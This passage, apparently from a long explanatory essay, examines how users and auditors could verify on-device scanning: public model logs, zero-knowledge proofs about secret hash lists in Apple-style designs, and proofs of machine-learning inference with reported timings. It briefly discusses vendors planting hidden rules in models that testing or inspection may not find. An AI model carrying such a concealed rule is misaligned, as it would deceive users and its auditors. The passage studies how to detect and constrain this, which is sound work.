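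Publishing the weights would let researchers look for such a rule, but a model can contain hidden functions that neither testing nor inspection reliably finds. A vendor that released one main version and four experimental ones every week would also give auditors 260 models a year to examine. They could reasonably concentrate on changes between versions, but they might then miss Ana's rule if it had been there from the start.

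The log also covers only what the vendor puts in it. Meta's manifest contains the hashes of the weights, the tokenizer and other files, but the post doesn't specify where WhatsApp stores the match threshold. If the threshold is in the app, Meta could change how often users see warnings without adding an entry to the model log. The same applies to the rule that exempts messages from contacts.

Even so, a log makes misconduct riskier. If a researcher discovers Ana's rule two years later, the vendor can't claim that it never released that version or that the file is a forgery. This works only if someone has kept the file, since the log contains just its hash.

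Logs are less useful for lists of abuse images. A log could have permanently recorded every change to the root hash that Apple planned to publish in 2021. But most researchers cannot lawfully possess the original images, so they couldn't have checked what a new entry represented.

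## Proofs about secret lists and models

A public log can record that a list of abuse image hashes has changed, but users can't see what changed because publishing the list would help offenders avoid detection. Scheffler and Mayer (2023), in *Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption*, a survey of scanning and filtering designs, point out that this secrecy also stops users from checking that a service looks only for what it claims. They found 82 works in which users had to rely on a promise or a secret held by the service. Only four of these works proposed a concrete way to check the promise or secret, beyond general appeals to honesty, audits, consent or trusted hardware.

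Cryptography offers a partial solution. A company could use zero-knowledge proofs to prove some facts about a list or a model without revealing anything else.

### Three guarantees for a hash list

In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer designed three such checks for systems like the one Apple proposed in 2021.

One check shows that outside groups approved the list. Child protection organisations sign it with a threshold signature, which is valid only if enough of them take part, for example three out of five. Every phone can then check the signature and refuse a list without a valid one, whereas Apple had proposed an audit in a secure room. An employee or intruder at the company could no longer add a leaflet to the list on their own. The organisations could still approve a bad entry under pressure, or because someone had disguised it as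 an abuse image.

Another check proves that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. Suppose a newspaper asks about a protest poster. In the earlier example of Apple's protocol with small numbers, the secret number α was 5, the public constant G was 1, and Apple published L = α·G = 5. Every real entry in the table is α times the value of a listed picture. If the poster's value is 9, Apple can publish Z = 45, the entry the poster would have, and anyone can see whether the table contains it. But Apple could cheat by publishing 46, so it also has to prove that it used the same α. A standard method takes four steps:

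1. Apple picks a random number r, say 4, and publishes A = r·G = 4 and B = r·9 = 36.
2. The newspaper replies with a random number c, say 3.
3. Apple answers with s = r + c·α = 19.
4. The newspaper checks that s·G = A + c·L (19 = 4 + 15) and that s·9 = B + c·Z (171 = 36 + 135).

With a false Z of 46, the last sum would be 174 and the check would fail. Apple could rig A and B to hide this only by guessing c in advance. Real systems, like the original protocol, use points on an elliptic curve instead of ordinary numbers.

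The proof covers only one hash. Apple's design required identical hashes, so a slightly cropped copy of the poster could be on the list even though the original isn't. The newspaper would need proofs for the versions people share, and new proofs whenever the list changed. The company also couldn't answer questions about every picture, because offenders would ask about abuse images. The method therefore suits well-known lawful pictures, such as campaign posters and famous news photographs.

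The remaining check ensures that users eventually learn about a match. Apple's design gave them no sign of one. Delaying the notice would let the police investigate before a suspect found out. Scheffler and colleagues promise this notice for false matches, while Scheffler and Mayer's survey describes the same protocol as covering true matches too. The broader version protects users better. If someone had put a leaflet on the list, a match with it would count as a true match, and a rule limited to false matches might not notify the user. A late notice can't undo the disclosure, but thousands of notices about the same leaflet would make its presence on the list hard to keep secret.

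### Costs and remaining trust

Scheffler and colleagues call their protocols practical and efficient, and they released a prototype. The code's listed topics include BLS signatures, which let several organisations combine their signatures into a single short one, so a phone would do little extra work if more organisations took part. For the proof of absence described above, Z and the proof together take about 100 bytes on a typical elliptic curve, so proofs for 10,000 lawful pictures would fit in about 1 MB.

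Signing every entry separately takes more work. In *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*, a Google paper, Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2023) propose that phones ignore any match without enough signatures from the organisations that supplied the entry. A log makes it possible to check that everyone has the same list, and auditors with access to the original material can rebuild the list. Only the user learns whether an item matched, and they can prove to an outsider who listed it. Using that proof may reveal that the user had the item, which is a problem if the item is illegal.

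The faster of the two designs by Thomas and colleagues sends the entire encrypted list to every phone to avoid revealing which items a phone looks up. If each entry has a 32-byte hash and a 64-byte signature, a list of 47.2 million entries would take up about 4.5 GB, slightly more than the Gemini Nano file that annoyed Chrome users. The slower design takes up less space. Both use cryptographic hashes, so they find only exact copies. Thomas and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should adopt the designs.

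Users must still trust whoever chooses the pictures. In *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk examined Apple's plan and concluded that only the judgement of NCMEC's staff would have kept other pictures out of NCMEC's hash set. They sketched a version in which Apple could search only for NCMEC's hashes and would need a judge's approval before opening the matching photos. Below the match threshold, Apple couldn't open any photos even with the judge's help. NCMEC would still decide what counted as a match.

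Canetti and colleagues also found a leak in a part of the system that Apple's security proof didn't cover. Apple's photo storage saves space by encrypting identical photos from different users into identical files. Suppose Ben and Carl both store the same listed photo, but only Ben passes the threshold. Apple can open Ben's copy and then see that Carl has the same file. This breaks Apple's promise to Carl, even though the proof about the matching protocol is still correct.

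Users also have to trust the software. Canetti and colleagues note that a company able to change it could bypass the scanning system entirely.

### Proving what a model computed

A vendor can also prove something about a model without revealing its weights. It first publishes a commitment, such as a suitable hash of the weights, so that any later change to them can be detected. The proof system then turns the model's computation into an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications, as *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) explains. A toy detector that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ needs two multiplications and one addition, while a language model needs billions of both. The vendor has to prove that it knows weights that match the commitment and that every addition and multiplication was done correctly with them.

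Sending all the steps would reveal the weights, and checking them would take as long as running the model. Many systems therefore encode the record of the computation as a polynomial and test it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points. If the verifier picks from 10³⁸ points, a false record has at most a one in 10³² chance of passing.

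*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a language model separately. The prover publishes a hash of the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, so the verifier can check that the proofs belong to the same computation. The verifier also compares the commitment with the announced identity of the model. The proofs take about 7 kB per layer for the sizes tested, and several machines can produce them in parallel.

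Producing the proofs takes the most computation. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) describes a choice between general systems, which are slow, and faster ones that work only for certain kinds of model. Its compiler produced proofs up to six times faster than an earlier general system. The table gives times from four other works: *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), *DiFR* (2025), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (2026).

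| Weights in the model | Proof system | Time to produce the proof | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | Plonky2 | 50 seconds | *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* |
| 15 million | halo2 | 275 seconds | *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* |
| 1 to 2 billion | zkLLMPoT | 41 to 59 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| 7 billion | zkLLM | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
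| 7 billion | ZKTorch | 2,646 seconds per token | *DiFR* |
| 13 billion | zkLLM | 803 seconds, plus 986 to commit | *DiFR* |
| 13 billion | zkLLMPoT | 131 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the machines and amounts of text differed. zkLLMPoT is also designed for proofs about training, and its times are for the parts of the computation it covers, measured on a passage of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Even so, proofs for models with over a billion weights now take about a minute.

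*DiFR* cites a much more pessimistic estimate for zkLLM, in which a 2,000-token answer would need 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proofs. The estimate assumes a new commitment for every token, but a commitment to fixed weights can be reused, which would reduce the 23 days to about 16 minutes. A detector that gives each message one score also needs only one pass through the model, not 2,000.

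### Whether a phone could do it

Nobody seems to have published measurements of such proofs on a phone. If a phone were as fast as the machine used for zkLLMPoT, proving a 1-to-2-billion-weight model's results for 50 messages a day would take about 40 minutes of continuous computing. At a tenth of that speed, which may still be optimistic, it would take about seven hours. A phone could not complete a proof before showing each warning. If a light first stage passed only one message in 20 to the larger model, the slower phone would need about 20 minutes a day, which might be tolerable while it was charging, provided it had enough memory.

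Checking a proof is much easier than producing one. For a model with 7 billion weights, zkLLM's proof was 183 kB and took 2.36 seconds to verify. A vendor could therefore produce a proof once on its own servers and let every phone check it.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers a much faster alternative based on spot checks. The prover commits to the model's internal values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals some of them for inspection. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds. But the security of this approach relies on different models producing distinguishable internal values rather than on standard cryptographic assumptions, and the prover has to reveal some weights. The method looks better suited to catching a company that substitutes a cheaper model than to finding a small change that affects one user.

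Many on-device models need neither kind of proof. If researchers can read the weights, they can hash the file and run the model themselves, which is faster and gives them more information. Proofs become useful if the vendor hides the model in isolated hardware or runs it on a server.

### Three statements a proof might support

Suppose a phone labels a message as a scam. A vendor might want to prove one of three statements:

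- This model produced this output.
- This is the model that the auditors reviewed.
- This model does only what the vendor declares.

Existing proofs can show that a model with specific committed weights produced the output. This rules out a made-up score, but the model could still be a bad one. The proof takes the input as given, so it doesn't show that the phone used the user's actual message. It also doesn't show what the app did with the score or whether a second model processed the same message.

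Auditors can sign the commitment after inspecting the model, and phones can compare it with the one in the proof to confirm that the model is the one reviewed. The two must match exactly, so even a harmless update needs a new review. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a looser check, in which the vendor publishes a fingerprint based on how the model refuses requests, with a zero-knowledge proof that the fingerprint came from the claimed weights. This could help identify a model's origin, but a close variant of the reviewed model might still contain a new hidden rule.

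It is harder to prove that the model does only what the vendor declares, because someone first has to define the declared purpose mathematically. Some limits are easy to define. A vendor could prove that a hash list has no more than a certain number of entries, and Scheffler and Mayer mention a scheme by Bartusek and colleagues that supports such a rule. But a limit of 50 million entries would not stop the vendor from including the hash of a leaflet.

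To prove that a model detects only scams, the vendor would need a formula that correctly decides whether any possible message is a scam, and with such a formula it wouldn't need the model. Canetti and colleagues similarly argue that checking the purpose of Apple's list would require a function that recognises abuse images, which is well beyond current technical ability and perhaps beyond what society and the law could define.

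A vendor could instead prove how a secret model performed on a fixed test. For example, it could prove that a detector passed the test suggested earlier, which uses three photos of each of 10,000 public figures. At 50 seconds per photo, the proofs would take one machine about 17 days, or 20 machines less than a day. This would be valuable evidence that the detector has no rule aimed at those people, and the auditors wouldn't need the weights. But the proof can't reveal anything that the test would miss, such as the hidden functions covered by the undetectability theorem.

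A proof of training could show that the weights came from a committed set of examples and a declared procedure. The vendor would then have to put any unwanted rule into the examples or the procedure, where auditors with access to both could look for it, though they would have to recognise it among perhaps millions of examples.

No vendor appears to have deployed any of these proofs for scanning on users' devices. Apple abandoned its photo-matching plan in December 2022. The last change to Scheffler and colleagues' prototype came the same month, according to *public-verification*, ecosyste.ms' index page for the code. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September review of ways to check AI systems in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference. It rated the technique as needing more research and development because proofs for the largest models still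 take far too much computation for commercial use. Proofs for a detector that fits on a phone take much less, and signatures on a hash list don't have this problem.
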